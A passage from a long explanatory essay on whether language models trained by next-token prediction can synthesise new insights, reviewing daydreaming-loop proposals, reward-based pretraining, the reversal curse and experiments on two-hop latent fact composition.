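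The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing. After a million bytes, it fell to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language and on how computers encode the script. The network also learned to count when given a sequence of consecutive numbers. By the time the numbers had five digits, it could carry across several nines.

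Other abilities were more approximate. After 8,192 examples, the network picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was twice the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. A system that had learned the usual rule of comparing digits from left to right would do almost as well on close numbers as on distant ones.

On a string of digits marking which numbers are prime, the network's loss after a million digits was 0.28 bits per digit, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only the frequency of primes at that point. Ruling out even numbers above 2 would lower the predictor's loss to about 0.30 bits, and ruling out multiples of three as well would lower it to about 0.25. The network could therefore have reached 0.28 by learning simple repeating patterns, without anything like the concept of a prime number. It did no better than guessing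 on the binary digits of π, which look random but follow from a definite rule.

The experiment is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce a general method of inference when the training material leaves little else to learn. It is weaker evidence of synthesis from ordinary text. The network combined evidence from a long prompt rather than facts stored in its weights, and the fall in its loss on Wikipedia may owe more to spelling and repeated phrases than to the articles' meaning. It still predicted Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose the settings of their language generator by how well the results transferred to natural language, so real languages had some influence on the design. And web pages share languages, unlike the generated texts, so a model trained on the web has many more chances to memorise.

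### What the argument needs

The argument that predicting text well requires synthesis holds only if synthesis leaves a trace in the training data, the data contains enough examples, and training finds the general solution rather than a shortcut. Experiments are needed to determine how often all three conditions are met.

If the doctors never measure sodium, no model, however large, can find the pattern in the relapses. The evidence also has to appear where combining the facts helps predict the text. The medical records have the two signs and the outcome on the same page, but the two findings in the tolvane story are in separate papers, so joining them may not improve a model's predictions.

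The number of examples matters because a model has many possible patterns to choose from. With 200 signs on each record, there are 19,900 pairs of signs. Suppose one pair always predicts the outcome correctly and every other pair does so half the time. After ten records, a wrong pair has one chance in 1,024 of a perfect score, so about 19 wrong pairs will look as good as the right one. After thirty records, almost certainly none will. A model would need more records to find a rule that fails one time in ten, and still more to find one involving three or four signs. For a disease with only a dozen published cases, the pattern may be in the text and still be impossible to identify.

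Even with plenty of records, gradient descent may not find the combination. In the table of relapses, a model gains nothing by learning about the rash alone or sodium alone, so small changes to the weights may hardly lower the loss, which could stay near 0.693 nats for a long time. Training would be easier to start if the rash alone predicted relapse with, say, 70% accuracy. A model that had learned only about the rash would then reach 0.611 nats and could improve from there. But it might also stop there, especially if it saw the same records repeatedly and could memorise the exceptions.

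Researchers can control the trace and the number of examples by writing the training data themselves. To find out whether the model has learned the combination or a shortcut, they have to test it on cases where the two give different answers. They can't tell from the training loss alone, because a memorised answer can have exactly the same loss as an inferred one.

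## The case that insight needs search, reflection or reward

A model could be good at combining facts and still never have an insight, because nothing makes it look for facts to combine. Some researchers therefore think predicting text gives a model knowledge and some judgement, but insight requires a further process. They disagree about whether that process is a search through memory, training by reward, or some way of inventing new premises.

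### A background search through memory

Gwern points to two differences between language models and human researchers. A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it doesn't learn from anything it works out later. It also computes only when somebody gives it a task, whereas a person's mind keeps working in the background, and a person may have an idea years after learning the facts behind it.

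He proposes a "day-dreaming loop" as a remedy. A program draws two pieces of text at random from a database, such as the finding that people with Harlow's disease lack enzyme K and the finding that tolvane raises it. It then prompts a model to find a deep and non-obvious connection between them, with hints such as whether the two describe a similar problem in different fields. Next, it prompts a model to act as a critic and score the answer from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program discards low-scoring answers and adds the rest to the database, and developers can also train the model on the answers that are kept.

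Each saved idea can then become half of a new pair, so the loop could reach an insight that needs three facts by saving a link between two of them and later combining it with the third. It would miss insights where no two of the facts are interesting together, but Gwern thinks these may be too rare to matter.

The loop depends on ideas being easier to judge than to generate. Most people can laugh at a pun they couldn't have made up, and a model might recognise a good idea that it would hardly ever produce. If it couldn't, running the generator for longer would only produce more ideas, with no way to pick out the good ones.

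Gwern puts an upper bound of 20 to 1 on the extra cost, "based on the human example", but doesn't show how he gets the figure. He also says a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task as the model alone, so both numbers are guesses. He expects few users to pay this "daydreaming tax". Developers might pay it instead and use the results to train small, cheap models.

### The number of pairs

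A store of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. If a model uses 1,000 tokens on each pair, checking them all takes about 500 trillion tokens. A company whose models write a trillion tokens a day for users, and 20 times as many for daydreaming, would finish in 25 days. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of facts, so with 100 million facts the same company would need almost 700 years. Gwern adds that some pairs would need checking again, because a link that looks dull now may look interesting once the model has learned more.

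Choosing pairs well would leave far fewer to check. Suppose the program considers only facts that share a technical term, as the two papers share enzyme K, and that each fact shares a term with 100 others. A million facts then give only 50 million pairs. This method would find tolvane, but it would miss links between facts described in different vocabularies, and Gwern suspects that the most distantly related pairs may be the important ones.

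The critic also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose one pair in a million is worth pursuing, which makes 500,000 good pairs. A critic that passes all of them and 1% of the bad pairs will let through 5 billion bad pairs, or 10,000 for every good one. For half of what it passes to be good, it can pass only one bad pair in a million. Mistakes also build up, because the loop saves whatever passes. Gwern worries that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial", meaning that a generator with enough attempts will find bad ideas that the critic wrongly passes. He wonders whether an outside judge should review ideas before the program saves them.

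Ideas are easier to judge in some subjects than in others. A computer can check a formal proof, but a critic that only reads can establish at most that tolvane deserves a trial.

### Attempts to build the loop

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software engineer Goedecke describes building a version with models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Even drawing random facts was hard, because repeatedly asking a model for a concrete fact produced only a small set. He instead asked for twenty at a time about one discipline after another. The links between facts were often vague, such as a touch screen that exploited the way fungi form networks. He got better results by restricting the ideas to mechanisms and giving the system a specific problem in a field he knew. He chose a familiar field because he often couldn't tell whether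 ideas in other fields were any good. The system then produced "a few genuinely novel ideas", but these were not unprompted insights, because Goedecke was supplying both the problem and the final judgement.

zby, in *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, tested whether models released before mid-2025 could reinvent Gwern's loop itself from a set of concepts, and reports that DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Here too a person had done the selecting, this time with the answer already known.

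A website called Daydream (2026) comes closer to the full design. Its program runs on a schedule and samples notes, feeds and its own earlier output to find mechanisms that unrelated fields describe under different names. Most runs produce nothing. The site published 18 short pieces over ten days in May 2026, but the only test it describes is the system's own evaluation.

In *ReMIND*, Sato (2026) tried a single pass of a similar process, with no feedback into memory. One model answers a prompt about two concepts, such as the periodic table and tarot cards. Another answers the same prompt at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. A judge picks out the most novel idea in the second answer, and the first model writes it up. In one run about time and space, the high-temperature answer mentioned a pulley, the judge extracted the claim that time acts as a pulley,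 and the final text developed this into a theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated the conventional answer 3 out of 5 for novelty and the pulley theory 5. Novelty scores rose for many combinations of models on two of the three themes, but no human rated the results, and a high novelty score is not evidence that the pulley theory is true.

The most careful experiment tests a simpler process that doesn't pair facts. Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, gave base models an opening sentence and made them continue it for 4,500 tokens with no task. Without intervention, they soon repeated themselves or wrote things like exam answer keys. Penalising repeated words helped, but inserting a change of subject every 150 tokens, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,", helped more.

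Claude Opus 5 judged passages on a scale from 0 to 10. In the main base model, the interruptions raised the average score for surprise from 1.60 to 3.02, and for connecting distant ideas from 1.32 to 3.68. But many passages were near-verbatim copies of what the model had written earlier, often too far back for the judge to see. With the copies excluded, the gain in surprise was still 1.19 points, but the gain in connection fell from 2.37 to 0.71. The judge had been mistaking repetition for synthesis, and a daydreaming loop would save and build on errors of this kind.

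Ono Filho also found that letting a judge decide when to interrupt added nothing. In another test, the model had to invent rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrived, and a program checked the results. Interruptions produced three to four times as many valid and distinct rules, but the best rule was no better than without them. So more variety doesn't guarantee better ideas, even when the ideas can be checked reliably, though a larger search or a stronger model might do better.

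### How much of the credit belongs to prediction

Someone who thinks prediction leads to synthesis can accept all of Gwern's proposal. The program that draws pairs and compares scores contains no information about enzymes. The generator has to work out how tolvane might help, and the critic has to distinguish that idea from a pun. Most of the knowledge they use comes from next-token training. On this view, the loop gives a model chances to use an ability it already has.

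Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, suggests that a model attached to a strict checker might deserve little credit for what it finds. A random number generator attached to a program that tests for primes will produce primes, but nobody would say that the generator was clever enough to discover them. How much credit the model deserves depends on how many attempts it needs. A model that finds a good link in a thousand tries, where random guessing would need a billion, contributes a great deal.

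The generator and critic learned from the same texts, which is also a weakness. If most of those texts repeat a mistake, the generator is likely to propose ideas based on it and the critic is likely to approve them. Using two different models helps only if their training differed enough for them to make different mistakes.

### Reward from the start

Gwern would add a search to a model that has already learned from text. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that learning from text first may be a mistake. Like Newman, they think most text omits the reasoning behind its results, and they add that a model can then lower its loss by picking up superficial patterns. They suggest that this leaves the model in a *local minimum*, a state that no small change improves although much better ones exist further away, and that later reinforcement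 learning may not get it out.

Han and colleagues draw an analogy with the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it improved through reinforcement learning, and its successor AlphaZero, which started from random play, surpassed it. Because the two systems also differed in other ways, the researchers ran a controlled comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. A player trained only by reward won every game against one trained only to imitate experts. The reward-only player also faced players that had imitated experts and then learned from reward, with a penalty for departing from the imitated style. It won 66% of games when the penalty was mild and 92% when the penalty was stricter.

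The difference between 66% and 92% comes from the penalty, so imitation isn't the whole explanation. The researchers agree that with no penalty and unlimited training, both methods could reach the same play. But they argue that developers of language models can't simply drop the penalty, because a model may then drift into gibberish that happens to earn a high reward.

They also tested a small language model, Qwen 1.5B, on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles to each other.

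| Further training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 94% | 93% |
| Example answers, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

The example answers taught the model to pick an option at once without writing any steps, so reinforcement learning had no steps to improve. This is good evidence that training on bare answers can do harm, but much weaker evidence against learning from text in general, since all three versions started from a model that had learned that way and already scored 89% before any further training. Han and colleagues describe the test as a proxy, because nobody can yet train a language model from scratch by reward alone.

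An untrained model would almost never earn a reward. With 40,000 possible tokens, a random string of ten has about one chance in 10⁴⁶ of matching a particular answer. The researchers would therefore begin with artificial puzzles that use few symbols, then move gradually towards language. They would also keep facts in a separate memory and use reward to teach the model what to fetch from it, so that it couldn't rely on memorised associations. But much of any improvement might come from the puzzles rather than the reward. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's network learned a general method of inference from artificial languages through next-token prediction alone.

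Reward also requires a way to score the result. A game of Go has a winner and a vector question has a right answer, so both can be scored. But if a model suggests tolvane while correcting a vet's punctuation, scoring the suggestion requires judging whether it was a discovery or a distraction, which is the same problem the critic has.

### Inventing new premises

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that models lack a more basic ability, the abductive "jump" to new axioms. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and *abduction* proposes a new cause or rule to explain a surprising result. Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that they can do ordinary abduction,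 such as choosing the known disease that best fits a patient's symptoms. But he argues that they can't invent an explanation for which no description yet exists.

His case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to correct. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches its weight, which is why heavy and light things fall at the same rate. They knew of one anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and blamed it on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to push it towards a new theory.

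Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates through empty space. When she lets go of objects, the floor rushes up, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which is the *equivalence principle*. Zahavy concedes that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. But he thinks that Einstein reached the principle by simulating a physical sensation, and that a model trained on text can't do this. He suggests using a *world model*, an AI system that simulates an environment in which it can act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences.

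It's not clear that a simulator would solve this problem. Newton's theory predicts ordinary physical events accurately, so a simulator trained on them would have no more reason than a text model to look for another theory. Zahavy also says that Einstein started from a conflict between theories, since Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance and the new theory of electromagnetism did not work that way. That conflict was in the written theories, and he grants that a model might spot it.

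Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, object that Max Planck didn't need to imagine a bodily sensation in 1900 when he proposed that energy comes in packets proportional to frequency. Planck was trying to explain measurements that existing theory got wrong, so his case suggests that insight doesn't need a body, but leaves open whether it needs an error signal. Balani and Panda argue that a model with fixed weights, however large, still has no mechanism that penalises its errors enough to force it to revise its beliefs. This argument applies less to a version of Gwern's loop that retrains the model on what the loop finds.

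Part of the jump can be tested. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested fourteen models on 259 problems to see whether they could give up their usual answer when the stated constraints excluded it. Several could, but the researchers had supplied the constraints, and the paper leaves open whether a model could propose them itself.

Human hypotheses may also be closer to synthesis than Zahavy suggests. Goedecke argues that people get new ideas by recombining old ones, mostly without noticing. The equivalence principle can be described this way. Physicists already knew that all objects fall at the same rate under gravity, and Newton's laws imply that objects in an accelerating box will also seem to fall at the same rate. The equal rate of fall connects these facts, and physicists could have written both down before 1907. Einstein still had to pick them out from everything else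 he knew and treat the match as a law of nature, when others had taken it for a coincidence.

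## Whether models learn to combine two stored facts

Suppose a model learns from one sentence that Ann's mother is Beth and from another that Beth was born in Cork. It is then asked where Ann's mother was born and must answer immediately. Researchers call this a *two-hop* question. It requires latent composition, which means combining the two facts internally, with Beth as the bridge. This is about the simplest test of synthesis, and a model that can't pass it is unlikely to manage longer chains without writing out the steps.

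Questions about real people make a poor test, because a web page in the training data may already state the combined answer. The most useful experiments therefore use invented facts, so that researchers know which sentences about them the model was trained on. The researchers first check that the model can recall each fact separately, then test whether it can combine them.

### One fact, asked backwards

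Models can have trouble with even a single stored fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) *fine-tuned* GPT-3, meaning they trained it a little further, on a small set of new text containing facts about invented celebrities. One fact was that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. They wrote each fact in 30 different ways, always keeping the name and description in the same order, and then asked the model about it in both directions.

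| Order in the training text | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. When a question reversed the order, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed, but it didn't help.

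GPT-4 can reverse a fact when the fact is in its prompt, so the models don't lack the logic. The failure seems to come from what a gradient step does. Training on the sentence about "Abyssal Melodies" raises the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" after the description, but it doesn't train the model to predict the description from the name.

Real facts show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues suspect that people write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more often than the reverse. They treat the result as tentative because they couldn't see GPT-4's training data and its developers may have trained it not to reveal personal information.

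The same problem could arise when the doctor asks which drug raises the enzyme that Harlow's patients lack. If the veterinary paper says that tolvane raises enzyme K, it names the drug before the enzyme, but to answer the question the model has to start from the enzyme and recall the drug. The model could fail at this even if it were good at combining facts.

Changing the objective or the data can reduce the curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, compared with 0% for Meta's Llama, which predicts the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but trained on every text backwards as well as forwards, leaving names and some other phrases intact. Their models did far better on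 reversal tasks than models trained only forwards with the same amount of computation. They argue that collecting more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are too rare.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models also do poorly at using a stored fact for anything except repeating it. Their models stored the facts perfectly and were good at stating a person's attributes. But they did poorly at classifying an attribute as odd or even, or at determining which of two people had the larger value, unless they used a chain of thought both in training and when answering. They almost never correctly identified which person had a given attribute, whatever the prompt.

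### Why the second step may need its own copy

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which consist of a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The computation for each token passes through the layers once, from bottom to top. Suppose a model has worked out by layer 5 that Ann's mother is Beth. It can now look up Beth's birthplace only in the layers above. If that fact is stored only in layer 3, the model can't use it here, even though it can easily recall it when somebody asks about Beth by name. To use the fact as a second step, the model needs another copy above layer 5.

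In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this arrangement. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 made-up entities, along with about 270,000 two-hop facts. The model had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to then it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. They kept training for around 50 times as long, and its accuracy on new questions rose to almost 100%. This late jump from memorising to a general solution is known as *grokking*.

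Wang and colleagues altered parts of the model's internal computation and measured the effect on its answers to see what had changed. The lower layers found the bridge, and over the extra training the upper layers gradually learned to take the second step. They explain the change by the fact that composing requires storing less than memorising. A model that memorises has to store all the single facts and two-hop facts in the training set, about 314,000 in all, while one that composes needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Training also pulled all the weights gently towards zero, which favours the solution that stores less.

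If the explanation is right, more two-hop facts per single fact should speed up the change, and they did. The experiment above used about seven. With 18, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more data at the same ratio did not have this effect.

However, the researchers had kept 5% of the single facts out of all the two-hop training examples. The model learned these facts just as well as the others, but it never learned to combine them with one another, even after two million training steps. A second copy of a fact lowers the loss only if some training example uses the fact as the second hop, so training did not push the model to make second copies of these facts.

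The model did much better at comparing stored facts, such as two people's ages, and this ability carried over to facts it had never compared in training. In a comparison, the model can look up both facts at the same time, so one stored copy of each should be enough. This result is more encouraging than Allen-Zhu and Li's, perhaps because Wang's models trained for much longer.

### Facts in separate documents

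Wang's model was tiny and read strings of three or four symbols. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied models that people use, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. They made up 693 two-fact chains about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, they fine-tuned the models on both facts and on the combined question, with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, they fine-tuned the models only on the two facts, in separate documents.

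The models could recall the separate facts, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write down the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, it was about the same for the correct city as for a random one, so there was no sign of partial success.

If the only problem were that the facts had ended up in the wrong layers, about half of the chains should still have worked by chance. Balesni and colleagues tried to correct the placement by training the marriages into the lower layers of Llama and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed. They then added a reward for representing the spouse internally, which the model learned to do for the chains it had practised on but not for new ones.

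They suspect that the internal state that makes a model write the bridge, "Hay", may be of no use for looking up facts about her. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay comes from, it learns to use "Hay" as an input. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes the name and then reads it.

Llama also scored above chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document, although placing ten unrelated chains between them brought its accuracy back down. This is weaker evidence of composition than it looks, because "Russ" comes before "Showing" in the same text, and the model can learn a direct association between them without combining the two facts.

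A different test gave better evidence. The researchers taught Llama that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. Its original training had already covered Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it immediately gave the right answer to roughly 20% of the combined questions. No text had linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

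It's not clear why one familiar fact makes such a difference. Wang's account suggests that training may already have produced the second copy, because ordinary text often refers to well-known things indirectly and then says something about them. There was no such earlier text about the couples. Each bridge also belonged to only one chain, so by Wang's account training would have done very little to encourage a general method.

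### Biographies in ordinary English

Fine-tuning might store facts differently from a model's original training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this possible problem in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birthday and an employer, and named one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups. One group also appeared in two-hop statements, such as a statement giving the birthday of somebody's friend, while the other appeared only in the biographies.

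Without the two-hop statements, a model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding the statements. The results for four of these ways are below, for people whose two-hop questions the model had not practised during fine-tuning.

| Two-hop statements in the training text | People who appeared in them | People who never did |
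|---|---|---|
| Name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Leave the bridge out | 54% | 1% |
| Some of each | 68% | 1% |
| Some of each, in English and in a database notation | 76% | 1% |

None of the nine mixtures helped with people who had never appeared in a two-hop statement. With the most successful mixture, the models still answered 82% of single-fact questions about these people correctly, so they hadn't just forgotten them. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Even for people in the favoured group, accuracy on questions that needed three facts stayed at about 1%.

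The first row of the table supports the suspicion that models get little practice at latent composition from ordinary text, which usually states both facts. When a sentence names the friend before giving the friend's birthday, the model can predict the birthday from the name in the text.

These models had at most 774 million weights, and the researchers tested the added statements only on the smaller ones. They also point out that real documents often mention related facts near each other, which might have some of the same effect as the added statements, but their data can't show whether it does.

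### Running the same layers twice

If the difficulty is that later layers can't look up a fact stored in a low layer, one remedy is to run the layers again. A *looped transformer* feeds the output of its top layer back into the bottom one. A birthplace stored in layer 3 is then available for the second step on the next pass, so the model doesn't need another copy in a later layer.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* on data like Wang's, with 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts. A four-layer transformer that ran once never learned to combine facts that appeared in none of the two-hop examples. When the same four layers ran twice, the model learned to do this after about 7,000 passes through the training data. With four runs, it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two runs of four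 layers, failed however long it trained. It could often find the bridge for these questions but couldn't take the second step.

The looped model first memorised its training examples, then learned to answer new questions about facts it had seen in combination, and only much later learned to answer questions about facts it hadn't seen in combination. *DiscoLoop* (2026) tracked a similar change in looped models trained on invented facts in natural language. At first, these models answered the two-hop training questions correctly in a single pass, presumably from memory. They then lost that ability as they came to rely on the second pass.

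This is good evidence that at least some kinds of transformer can combine facts they haven't practised combining. But the training data contained many two-hop facts, nearly seven for every single-hop fact. Kohli and colleagues, like Wang, also trained their models to predict only the answer.

### Scoring every token

Next-token training scores a model on every word, not just the answer, even where several words would do equally well. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) scored every token, and its models learned to answer new two-hop questions, though the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. But the test questions came from the same pool as the training questions, so the results don't show what happens with facts a model has never seen in combination.

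Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, set out to test this. They generated two separate worlds, here called A and B, with 500 entities each. Every entity has ten facts that link it to others in its own world, which makes 10,000 single facts altogether, and the model trains on all of them. It also trains on 10,000 two-hop sentences, all from world A. The sentences follow a fixed pattern, which with ordinary words would look like this:

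- Ann 's mother is Beth .
- Ann 's mother 's birthplace is Cork .

The main test is 2,000 two-hop questions from world B. No entity in that world appears in a two-hop training sentence, so a model can answer them only if it has a method for combining facts that works on facts it has never combined.

A standard eight-layer transformer, a plain looped transformer and Zhang and Chen's version of the DiscoLoop model all got at most 1.2% of these questions right, whether training scored every token or only the answer. All three also did poorly on new questions from world A. There were only two two-hop sentences for each fact in that world, far fewer than Kohli's models had, which may be why the plain loop failed here.

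To study the effect of the objective, the researchers needed a model that could succeed, so they designed a family of looped transformers called Baton, of which the most important is Baton-Q0. On its first pass through the layers, a separate part of the model predicts the word that would come next if the sentence had stopped at "Ann 's mother is". The model converts the prediction into the *embedding* of "Beth", the list of numbers that stands for the word whenever it appears in a text, and makes it available to the second pass. The second pass can then look up the birthplace much as if the text had contained Beth's name. This addresses the problem Balesni and colleagues suspected, that the bridge was in the wrong form.

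The design also stops the model from copying its own first guess at the answer. Otherwise, the model could memorise answers on the first pass and repeat them on the second, without practising the second step.

| Model | What training scores | Highest accuracy on world B | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, looped and DiscoLoop | Either | At most 1.2% | At most 1.2% |
| Baton-Q0 | Only the answer | 99% | 99% |
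| Baton-Q0 | Every token | 78% | 49% |

The Baton figures are averages over six runs. When only the answer was scored, every run ended at 96% or above, but when every token was scored, the runs ended between 14% and 86%. So next-token training produced latent composition of unpractised facts, but the ability partly disappeared as training went on. Accuracy on new questions from world A remained at 100%, so a researcher who tested only those would have missed the decline.

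Baton-H, a simpler related model, shows how directly the two aims can conflict. It has no separate part for the bridge, so it has to work out "Beth" at the same position where it predicts "birthplace", the word after "Ann 's mother 's". The model got nearly every world B question right when only the answer was scored, because nothing else competed for that position. Scoring every token pushed the position towards "birthplace", and the model then got none right. When Zhang and Chen removed that one target, average peak accuracy rose to 93%, although accuracy later fell back to 6%.

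### Splitting the gradient

Baton-Q0 is designed to avoid this conflict, so its decline needs another explanation. Zhang and Chen looked for one by dividing the effect of the next-token loss into parts.

Most words in the researchers' sentences can be predicted with certainty from the words before them, but the word after "Ann 's mother 's" can't. Ann's mother, Beth, has ten facts, so any of ten words could come next. The training set contains about two of them after this opening, selected by chance when the researchers sampled the sentences. A predictor that treated all entities alike would give each of the ten words a probability of 10%.

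For each candidate word, the gradient at this point is the model's probability for it minus the target, which is 1 for the actual word and 0 for the rest. A negative result means that training raises the word's score. Zhang and Chen write this difference as a sum:

model − target = (model − even-handed) + (even-handed − frequency) + (frequency − target)

Here "even-handed" is the 10% and "frequency" is how often the word follows this opening in the training set. Suppose that the opening appears twice, once with "birthplace" and once with "employer", and that the model gives "birthplace" a probability of 20%. When the example with "birthplace" comes up, the sum is

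0.2 − 1 = (0.2 − 0.1) + (0.1 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 1)

The first bracketed term is a small push down, towards the sensible general prediction. The second is a push up, towards chance patterns in this training set, which the model can fit only by memorising. The third comes from whichever example the model is training on. It reverses direction when "employer" comes up, so it averages to zero, but it never dies away.

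The researchers could remove parts of the sum by changing the targets at the uncertain positions.

| Target at the uncertain positions | Highest accuracy on world B | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next word | 78% | 49% |
| Frequencies in the training set | 93% | 73% |
| Even-handed probabilities | 93% | 58% |
| None (only answers scored) | 99% | 99% |

Removing the example-by-example noise helped, but also removing the incentive to memorise didn't help any further. Accuracy still fell when the targets contained nothing to memorise. This is surprising because memorising lowers the loss at this position by an average of 1.37 nats per two-hop sentence, which would seem to explain why a model gives up composition.

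Zhang and Chen traced much of the loss in accuracy to the target word after "Ann 's mother 's". With even-handed targets everywhere, dropping this one target kept final accuracy at 99%. When the model was otherwise trained only on answers, adding this target lowered final accuracy to 37%. With ordinary targets, dropping it raised final accuracy only from 49% to 61%, so other targets also reduce accuracy. Ordinary writing often describes somebody and then immediately says something about them, so language models are constantly trained on targets of this kind.

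### Both facts recalled, and the answer lost

At the end of training, the models that had scored more than the answer still recalled every individual fact in world B, so forgetting doesn't explain the decline. In 17 of those 18 runs, they also found the right bridge for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Inserting the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by no more than 18 percentage points. So a model could work out that Ann's mother is Beth and say that Beth's birthplace is Cork, but still give the wrong birthplace for Ann's mother.

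The failure happens on the second pass, at the position where the model produces its answer. In some runs the final stage of computation turned more than half of the correct answers into wrong ones, but most of the decline happened before that stage. Changing the optimiser's settings late in training helped some runs and hurt others. Zhang and Chen say they don't know how the extra targets damage the second step.

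This evidence comes from a single preprint, dated 18 November 2026. Its looped models have about 3.4 million weights and were trained 3,000 times on the same 20,000 sentences, all in one pattern, whereas a large language model may be trained on most of its text only once or a few times. A decline that appears late in such repetitive training might never occur in ordinary training. With another common way of representing word order, even models trained on answers alone fell from a peak of 99% to 82%, which makes the difference between the two objectives less clear.

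Results for the baseline also disagree. *DiscoLoop* reports about 98% on unpractised facts, while Zhang and Chen's 32 attempts with their own version all failed. They found that their version copied its first-pass answers. When they blocked the copying, two runs in the original format reached 97% and 100%. *DiscoLoop* leaves out some settings, so they can't tell how its models avoided the problem.

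### Objective, architecture or data

When a standard transformer fails to combine stored facts, the main cause is probably its architecture and training data rather than the objective. Wang's model and Zhang and Chen's eight-layer model both failed on unpractised facts even when training scored only the answer. They failed because the architecture needs a second copy of a fact and nothing in the data led the models to form one. Data that uses a fact as a second step many times can make up for this, which may be how Llama answered some of the questions about Scala. But each fact needs its own practice, so this helps least with obscure findings that nobody has yet connected to anything, and a new synthesis would have to come from those findings.

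Looping removes the need for the second copy, and Kohli's results show that this can be enough when combined facts are common and training scores only the answers. The objective matters more once the architecture makes composition possible. Baton-H could compose when training set no objective at the bridge's position, but not when it had to predict the next word there. Baton-Q0 learned to compose under either objective but reliably kept the ability under only one. The reversal curse also suggests that the objective matters, since a model trained to fill in gaps shows it much less.

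None of these studies combined a looped model, Kohli's large number of two-hop facts and a loss on every token, which would be the most informative test. There is slight evidence that adding more two-hop sentences wouldn't make next-token training succeed. When Zhang and Chen doubled the number of these sentences, Baton-Q0's final accuracy fell from 52% to 29% over the same four runs.

All these failures occur when a model has to answer at once. Most of them go away if it can write "Beth" first, and a developer who only wants correct answers to two-hop questions can let it do so. Writing out the intermediate step helps less with unprompted insight. When the vet asks for corrections to the sheep paper, the paper already mentions the bridge, enzyme K, so the model only has to get from the enzyme to Harlow's disease. But the neurology paper introduces the disease before the enzyme, so the model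 may have learned to recall the enzyme from the disease but not the disease from the enzyme.

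## Whether models infer what many documents imply together

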